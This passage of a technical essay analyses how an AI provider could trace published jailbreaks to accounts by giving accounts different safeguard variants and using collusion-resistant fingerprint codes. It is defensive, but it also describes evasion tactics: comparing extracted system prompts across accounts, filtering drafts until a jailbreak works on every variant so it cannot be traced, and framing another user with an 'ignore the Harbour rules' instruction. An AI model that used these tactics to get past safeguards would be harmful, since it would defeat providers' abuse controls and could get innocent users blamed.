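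A provider that suspends accounts based on a trace should work out how many innocent accounts would match by chance among all the accounts it searched, because a claim that the trace is "97% accurate" doesn't give that number.

### Starting from fewer suspects

Identifying the account takes fewer variants if other evidence has already reduced the number of possible accounts. A provider might search its logs for accounts that used the affected model in the weeks before the jailbreak appeared and asked about the same subject as the jailbreak. If 10,000 accounts remain, singling out one takes about 13 bits instead of 30, and 1,024 variants cut the list to about ten, few enough for an investigator to read each account's records.

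Tracing a jailbreak within a shortlist of accounts works only if the source is on the list. If a list of ten accounts has an 80% chance of including the source, each account has about an 8% chance of being the source. The provider should also choose the accounts using criteria that the variants don't affect. If it selects accounts that triggered many refusals, and some variants refuse slightly more often than others, users with the stricter variants will be overrepresented among the suspects before the trace begins.

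Unreliable readings also matter less when the list of candidate accounts is short. Reading the 17 components with 80% accuracy would narrow 10,000 accounts to the equivalent of about 380. That is too many to accuse, but the provider could begin its review with the accounts that best match the readings.

A single match is strong evidence when the provider already has a very short list of suspects. Suppose it suspects 100 accounts and thinks there is a 50% chance that the source is among them. It traces the exploit without error to one of 1,024 variants, and exactly one of the 100 accounts had that variant. The probability that this account is the source rises from 0.5% to about 91%. Variants are therefore much better for testing an existing suspicion than for finding a suspect among a billion users.

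### Redrawing variants between exploits

A provider can also gather evidence from several exploits by the same person. If each account keeps its variant, a second exploit only confirms the first trace and leaves the same 1.17 million suspects. The provider learns more if it randomly reassigns the variants to accounts after each exploit.

Suppose someone publishes three exploits under one forum name, and the provider has redrawn its 1,024 variants between them. It traces each one perfectly and looks for accounts that had the right variant all three times. The number of innocent accounts that match by chance is, on average,

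1,200,000,000 ÷ 1,024³ ≈ 1.1

After three exploits, the provider would be left with the source and, on average, about one innocent account. If it picked one of these accounts at random, it would be right about 60% of the time. A fourth exploit would lower the average number of innocent matches to about 0.001.

The fourth exploit also helps check whether one account is behind all of them. If the first three exploits had come from three different accounts, there would be a 67% chance that some innocent account matched all three. With four, the chance would be about 0.1%.

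Redrawing which accounts get which variants needs no new ones, so it adds no work checking that each variant treats users equally well. It also makes a small, thoroughly tested set more useful. With 37 variants and 1.2 billion users, an average of 0.5 innocent users would still match by chance after six exploits, and 0.01 after seven.

The calculation assumes every trace is correct. If the provider identifies the right variant 90% of the time, it gets all three right only 73% of the time. The rest of the time, the source drops off the list. If the provider instead keeps every account that matches at least two of the three traces, the source stays on the list 97% of the time, along with about 3,400 innocent accounts. When readings are less clear, the provider can combine the evidence from several exploits using the likelihood calculation it uses to rank variants. If it reads 17 components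 with 80% accuracy, it would need about ten exploits for the source to rank first 95% of the time.

Combining traces from several exploits also assumes that the same account produced them all. A forum name may belong to a group or to someone who reposts other people's work. If one person publishes each exploit under a new name, the provider has no reason to combine the traces. An attacker can also develop each exploit on a different account, which defeats the method even if every individual trace is correct.

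Each time the provider redraws which account gets which variant, the assignments have to be random and independent. Redrawing makes it more important to know when the attacker developed each exploit. An exploit started before a redraw and finished after it may carry traces of two variants. If the provider redraws once a month, four useful exploits take at least three months to accumulate. Frequent redraws would make exploits harder to date and would annoy developers.

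The table gives the number of variants or exploits needed for three goals. It assumes perfect readings, except in the column for 80% accuracy. The variant counts for identifying a single account assume that every suspect has a different variant. If the provider instead assigned that many variants at random, the source would share its variant with about one other account on average. The provider would need 100 times as many variants to cut the risk of matching an innocent account to about 1%.

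| Goal | Variants needed among 1.2 billion users | Components needed at 80% accuracy, at least | Variants needed among 10,000 suspects | Exploits needed with 1,024 redrawn variants, 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A group of about a million | 1,200 | 37 | none | 1 |
| A shortlist of about ten | 120 million | 97 | 1,000 | 3 |
| One account | 1.2 billion | 109 | 10,000 | 4 |

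## Attackers who use several accounts

The counts in the previous section assume that the attacker uses one account, but opening a second one is usually easy. Zhang and colleagues, who gave each buyer's image classifier a secret add-on, treat subscribing under several names as collusion, equivalent to several buyers pooling their copies.

### What a second account adds

An attacker with two accounts can send the same message from both and look for differences in the safeguards. If ten components of the safeguards each have two versions, and the provider picks a version of each at random for every account, two accounts will differ in about five components. Differences in the system prompt are the easiest to find, because an attacker who extracts both prompts can compare them and see every reworded sentence.

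However, the attacker can keep only the wordings that work on both accounts, without understanding the differences. In the activation-watermarking experiment by Aremu and colleagues, 37% of the prompts that escaped one key's detector also escaped another's. At that rate, an attacker would need, on average, about 2.7 prompts that work on one account to find one that also works on a second.

That average may combine exploits that work everywhere with others that rarely transfer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of working drafts get through on every variant, and that each of the others has a 21% chance on any other variant. The overall rate is still 37%, but every extra account weeds out more of the drafts that depend on one variant:

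| Accounts the draft must work on | Working drafts needed for each one kept | Kept drafts that work on every variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 85% |
| 4 | 4.8 | 96% |

Replay can't trace a jailbreak that works on every variant, so in this example an attacker with four accounts can make almost every exploit untraceable by doing about five times as much work.

Extra accounts also help an attacker find the weakest safeguards. If a provider divides its accounts evenly among five classifier thresholds, someone with five accounts has a 67% chance of having at least one with the most lenient threshold, and someone with ten has an 89% chance.

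### How quickly an attacker can learn a variant

Kaneko and Baldwin's formula also gives the minimum number of queries an attacker needs to identify an account's variant. With 1,024 variants and a 5% error rate, the attacker needs about 8.5 bits of information, which takes at least 85 queries if each answer leaks 0.1 bits and at least 850 if each leaks 0.01 bits. Giving each of 1.2 billion users a different variant would only raise these minimums to about 280 and 2,800, so a provider can't hide variants simply by adding more.

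The information the attacker can see matters much more. In tests on seven models, attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Showing them the probabilities of the model's tokens cut this to about a hundred, and showing them its full reasoning cut it to a few dozen. Making the answers less random reduced the amount of information leaked. These attacks aimed to extract system prompts, jailbreak models or recover deleted text, and nobody has tested how many queries it takes to identify a variant. Still, the results give a provider that uses variants another reason to hide token probabilities and raw reasoning.

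The paper's main formula, log₂(1/ε) ÷ I, describes how the number of queries needed grows, not the exact minimum. Here ε is the error rate and I is the number of bits leaked per query. For example, if one answer reveals with certainty which of two versions of a component an account has, I is 1 bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives nearly seven at a 1% error rate.

The calculation for variants also assumes that the attacker knows how each variant would respond. An outsider doesn't know this and would have to compare accounts, which is slow when the differences are small. Telling a 50% success rate from a 44% one takes an attacker more than 300 attempts per account, just as the provider needs more than 300 replays per variant. The provider can run its replays privately, but the attacker's attempts appear in the provider's logs and may lead to a suspension.

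### Codes that withstand collusion

Cryptographers have studied collusion since the 1990s, mostly to protect films and software. In *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*, Boneh and Shaw consider buyers who compare their copies to find the hidden marks and then alter them. Their theory rests on the marking assumption that colluders can change a mark only where their copies differ. Where the copies agree, the colluders can't tell the mark from the rest of the content.

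Suppose each copy has six marks with two possible settings:

| Copy | Marks |
|---|---|
| First colluder | 0 1 1 0 1 0 |
| Second colluder | 0 0 1 1 1 1 |
| One possible mixture | 0 1 1 1 1 0 |

The colluders can choose freely at the second, fourth and sixth marks, but the other marks stay the same. The mixture matches neither colluder's copy and might match an innocent buyer's. A good code must therefore leave enough evidence in any mixture to identify at least one colluder. It can't guarantee that all of them will be identified, because they can always publish one copy unchanged.

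Boneh and Shaw's basic code orders the accounts and groups the marks into blocks. In block 6, accounts 1 to 6 have setting 1 and all later accounts have setting 0. In block 7, accounts 1 to 7 have setting 1. The provider then shuffles all the marks. Only account 7 has different settings in these two blocks, so colluders without its copy can't tell the two blocks' marks apart and will treat them alike, apart from chance. If the two blocks differ greatly in the published copy, account 7 took part.

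This code works against any number of colluders but needs a very large number of marks. Blayer and Tassa's *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme* gives the length as proportional to n³ × ln(n/ε), where n is the number of accounts and ε is the error rate. For a million accounts, n³ alone is 10¹⁸. Boneh and Shaw also built a shorter code that works against at most c colluders, and its length grows with c⁴.

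Tardos's *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003) reduced the length to about the square root of that. For each mark, the method draws a probability p and gives each account setting 1 with that probability. To draw p, it picks a random angle between nearly 0 and nearly 90 degrees and squares its sine, which makes values close to 0 and 1 more common. As a result, for roughly four marks in ten, one of the settings goes to fewer than a tenth of the accounts. A rare setting in a published copy is strong evidence against the accounts that received it.

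The provider then gives every account a score. It goes through the marks for which the published copy shows setting 1 and adds

+√((1 − p) ÷ p), if the account also has setting 1
−√(p ÷ (1 − p)), if the account has setting 0

If only a tenth of accounts have setting 1, an account that has it gains 3 points, and one that doesn't loses a third of a point. An innocent account's gains and losses cancel out on average, because the colluders' choices don't depend on its settings. The colluders' combined score rises, because every setting in the mixture came from at least one of them.

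With k = ln(1/ε), rounded up, Tardos used these values:

number of marks = 100 × c² × k
accuse if score > 20 × c × k

Here ε is the highest acceptable chance of accusing one particular innocent account. For one in a billion, k is 21. Blayer and Tassa reworked the proof and found that codes about four times shorter are still secure, and that in simulations codes at least 16 times shorter were enough. The last two columns apply these factors:

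| Colluders | Marks, with Tardos's values | Score needed | Marks, about 4 times shorter | Marks, 16 times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,400 | 840 | 2,100 | 525 |
| 5 | 52,500 | 2,100 | 13,100 | 3,300 |
| 10 | 210,000 | 4,200 | 52,500 | 13,100 |

Tardos's original values leave a large safety margin. With 8,400 marks, an innocent account's score has a standard deviation of at most about 92, so the accusation threshold of 840 is at least nine standard deviations away. His values also make missing every colluder far less likely than accusing an innocent person, which is the wrong priority. Blayer and Tassa suggest accepting a 75% chance that a leak goes unsolved. Colluders who keep leaking would still be caught after about four leaks on average. A provider tracing jailbreaks should also accept more unsolved leaks to avoid accusing innocent people.

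The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each account separately, so among 1.2 billion users it would allow an average of 1.2 false accusations per exploit. To keep the chance of accusing any innocent user below one in a thousand, k must rise to 28. The original formula then gives 11,200 marks for two colluders and 280,000 for ten.

Tardos proved that, at reasonable error rates, no code can be shorter than his by more than a constant factor, so code length must still grow with c², the square of the number of colluders. The codes that Skoric and Oosterwijk (2012) analysed in *Binary and q-ary Tardos codes, revisited* also grow at this rate. Codes that never accuse an innocent person exist, but each mark must have more possible settings than there are colluders, so two-way components can't be used in them once two accounts collude.

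By the generous count in the previous section, a provider has 17 two-way components. The shortest code in the table needs 525 marks for two colluders, so the provider would have to collect 31 exploits from the same pair of accounts, draw new settings after each one and read every component correctly.

### Why safeguards break the marking assumption

A pirated film contains some version of every mark, because cutting out the marked scenes would spoil it. An exploit can avoid a mark by working under both settings of the component that carries it, which also makes the exploit better because more people can use it.

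The marking assumption can fail even at marks the colluders can't detect. Suppose both of an attacker's accounts have the same version of a system-prompt sentence. Under the assumption, the exploit must carry that version. But the attacker may have written a story that works with any version, without knowing that the sentence varies. A single attacker can also do this by accident. For example, about 80% of the LAA attack's strings came out identical with and without a personality in the system prompt.

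Replaying the exploit can also give a reading that matches a setting neither of the attacker's accounts has. This occurs if the exploit happens to work better against a third account's safeguards than against those the attacker developed it on. Tardos's limit on false accusations still holds, because it requires only that the readings be independent of an innocent account's random settings. But the guarantee of catching a colluder no longer holds, because it assumes that every reading matches a setting that at least one colluder had.

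*Digital Fingerprinting Codes* (Barg, Blakley and Kabatiansky, 2003) constructs codes that still work when colluders alter or erase some of the bits in their copies. When marks are lost at random, the provider mainly needs a longer code. If four out of five components gave no reading, it would need at least 42,000 components instead of 8,400 for two colluders. But the provider has to decide in advance what share of lost marks the code will tolerate, and an exploit that works on every variant loses all of them.

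The marking assumption holds better for text that an attacker copies from the safeguards. If two colluders quote the hidden system prompt in an exploit, they can mix sentences from their two versions, but they can't quote a version that neither has unless they guess it or find it online. They can also leave out the quotations.

### Dividing the suspects after each leak

Amos Fiat and Tamir Tassa proposed a way to trace colluders while they are still leaking. In their dynamic scheme, the distributor divides customers into groups and gives each group a different version of the next part of a broadcast. The version in the pirate copy shows which group contains a pirate, and the distributor then divides that group again for the next part.

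A provider could do the same with safeguards. With 1.2 billion users and 37 variants, one perfectly traced exploit leaves about 32 million suspects. The provider then spreads all 37 variants over those suspects, and a second exploit leaves about 880,000. Six exploits are enough to single out one account. Randomly reassigning variants among all users, as in the previous section, takes about as many exploits, so the main advantage of dividing the suspects comes when there are several sources.

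When exploits come from two accounts, one of the accounts may be outside the group that the provider is dividing. The provider therefore gives all accounts outside that group one shared variant, different from those used inside it. If an exploit points to the shared variant, there must be another source outside the group, and the provider starts dividing the outside accounts too. This takes at most five variants at a time, two for the halves of each suspect group and one for everyone else. But the two accounts can take turns producing exploits, and the provider may need about 60 exploits before either account is alone in its group.

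Tracing works only if the attacker keeps publishing, uses the same accounts throughout and writes exploits that work on only one variant. A television pirate has to keep broadcasting to keep customers, and the distributor can change the marks from one minute to the next. By contrast, someone who posts one jailbreak and disappears gives the provider only one observation. The provider can encourage new exploits by blocking each published one, but each round then lasts as long as the attacker needs to develop a replacement. The attacker may also notice that the safeguards have changed and switch to new accounts.

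### Experiments with colluding attackers

The published collusion experiments use image classifiers. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker averages the outputs of all their copies of the classifier, looks for a small change to a picture that fools the average, and keeps only pictures that also fool every copy individually. Averaging tends to cancel out what is peculiar to each copy and leave the weaknesses they share. The test assumed the attacker had reconstructed each copy's internal workings, which is harder than using an ordinary account. The pictures fooled another buyer's copy more often when the attacker had more copies, but the rate rose only gradually.

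*Adaptive Attractors* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2023) examines why the defence weakens. An attack on one copy usually gets most of its effect from either the buyer's add-on or the original classifier. When an attack used eight copies together, the add-on had less influence. The original classifier is the same for every buyer, so an attack that relies on it will work on other copies too and carries little trace of its origin.

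They responded by varying the weight of the add-on from picture to picture. The add-on strongly influences pictures that are very easy or very hard for the classifier to label, and has little influence on those in between. With a fixed weight, the attack's success on another buyer's copy rose linearly with the number of colluding copies. With the variable weight, it levelled off at about 15%, even with 40 copies. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures was 95.1%, slightly better than with the fixed weight.

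If a similar design worked for a language model, an exploit made with 40 accounts would still fail on about 85% of the other accounts, and the provider could rule those out. But the experiment measured only whether attacks worked on other copies and did not try to identify the colluders. It also showed this result for only one attack. A second attack could handle at most ten copies on CIFAR-10 and eight on the traffic signs, too few to show whether its success rate would level off or keep rising.

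Hu and colleagues tried to identify the colluders among their ten masked copies, each of which blanks out a random half of the pixel values. When two attackers combine their altered pictures, for instance by averaging them, the values that both copies blank out still change little. The investigator therefore lists the shared blank positions for every pair of copies and picks the pair whose positions changed least. This method relies on the marking assumption that colluders can't disturb the marks they share.

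With two attackers, the investigators named both correctly in 56% to 85% of cases, depending on the data, the model and the attack. These figures are averages over six ways of combining the pictures. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time, since ten copies make 45 possible pairs. With a single attacker, the investigators were right 91% to 97% of the time. Three attackers were harder to identify, and the investigators did better when they had several pictures from the same attackers.

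The method doesn't scale well. The investigator has to know how many attackers there were, and finding two among 1,000 copies means comparing 499,500 pairs. The shared evidence also shrinks quickly, because each extra attacker halves the number of positions that all their copies blank out. In a small colour picture with 3,072 values, two attackers' copies have about 768 blanked positions in common, and ten attackers' copies have only about three.

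Hu and colleagues also simulated a weaker attacker than Zhang and colleagues did. Hu's colluders made separate pictures and combined them afterwards, which did little to help the pictures fool other copies. Two people with different chatbot accounts would more likely work on one text and test each draft on both accounts. Nobody appears to have tested whether investigators can trace that kind of attack.

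### Marks in the model's own answers

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) applies collusion-resistant codes to the text that a language model writes, not to its safeguards. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the model's choice of words that someone with the secret key can detect. The provider gives each user a code of zeros and ones and has two secret keys for each position in the code, one for 0 and one for 1. It generates the user's text with the keys that match their code. Testing a text for all the keys recovers the code, or enough of it to identify the user.

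The paper proves that this can identify at least one of up to c colluding users while almost never accusing anyone else. The proof covers people who send many prompts and edit the answers, and it uses codes that tolerate a set share of erased marks. The amount of text needed grows with

c² × (log c)² × log n

where n is the number of users. By this formula, ten colluders require about 275 times as much text as two. Checking whether a text has a watermark at all remains fast and works on shorter passages.

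An account-specific watermark could help a provider when an attacker publishes the model's answer as proof that a jailbreak works. Unlike varied safeguards, the watermark could point to the account that generated the answer even if the jailbreak worked equally well on every variant. A jailbreak written by a person would carry no watermark, but one written by the same model might. Most posts would probably be too short to trace, and an attacker can publish the jailbreak alone or blank out the answer.

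### Framing an innocent account

Tardos's code protects an innocent user no matter how many people collude. The limit of c colluders matters only for catching one of them. The protection depends on the settings being random and unknown to the colluders, because anyone who knows an innocent user's settings can steer the mixture towards them.

Users may reveal their settings without realising it. Suppose someone posts an extracted system prompt on a forum, and it mentions the "Harbour rules", a name that only one variant uses. An attacker who wants to get that person into trouble can develop a jailbreak on another account and include an instruction to ignore the Harbour rules. The phrase would then point the provider to the wrong variant. Replaying the jailbreak on each variant may expose the trick, but not if it works on all of them.

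A more patient attacker could open accounts until one has the same variant as the victim's, then develop the jailbreak there. With 37 equally common variants, this takes 37 accounts on average, and with 1,024, about a thousand. Replay and wording would then both correctly point to the variant used to develop the jailbreak, but the victim would be among the suspects because the attacker had matched the victim's variant.

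A provider can make it harder for attackers to frame another user by varying some components with no visible wording, such as the way a classifier weighs its scores, and by changing the variants regularly. The best protection is to check the account's own records, because a framed user will not have sent the failed drafts that usually precede a published jailbreak. If the provider has deleted those records, it should not act on a match alone, especially if the user's settings were public.

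### What extra accounts cost

With the Tardos code, doubling the number of colluding accounts doubles the attacker's costs but quadruples the number of marks the provider needs. At $20 a month each, ten accounts cost $200 a month, and tracing them would take 210,000 marks by the original formula. If higher prices or identity checks limit an attacker to five accounts instead of ten, the provider needs a quarter as many marks.

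A provider can also make extra accounts less useful without making them more expensive. If it gives the same variant to all accounts that seem to belong to one person, judging by payment card, device or internet address, the attacker has no differences to compare. If the provider links only eight of an attacker's ten accounts, the attacker has at most three variants, and the formula gives 18,900 marks instead of 210,000. Wrongly linking two strangers does little harm because they only share a variant, so the provider can link accounts on much weaker evidence than it would need to suspend them.

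Comparing accounts may also expose the attacker, because it involves sending nearly identical and often harmful messages from each account within a short time. Few ordinary users do this, but developers and safety researchers sometimes do, so the pattern should lead to a closer look rather than an automatic ban. An attacker can hide the pattern by waiting between tests or rewording the messages, but rewording makes the comparison less reliable.

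Tracing is more practical for products that only vetted customers can use, such as the cybersecurity models that Anthropic and OpenAI reserve for approved defenders. There are fewer suspects, and an attacker can't easily get several approvals under different names. Applying the same checks to a general chatbot would shut out people who lack identity documents or don't want to share them. It would also encourage attackers to buy or steal accounts that have already passed the checks, and a correct trace would then lead to the account's original owner.
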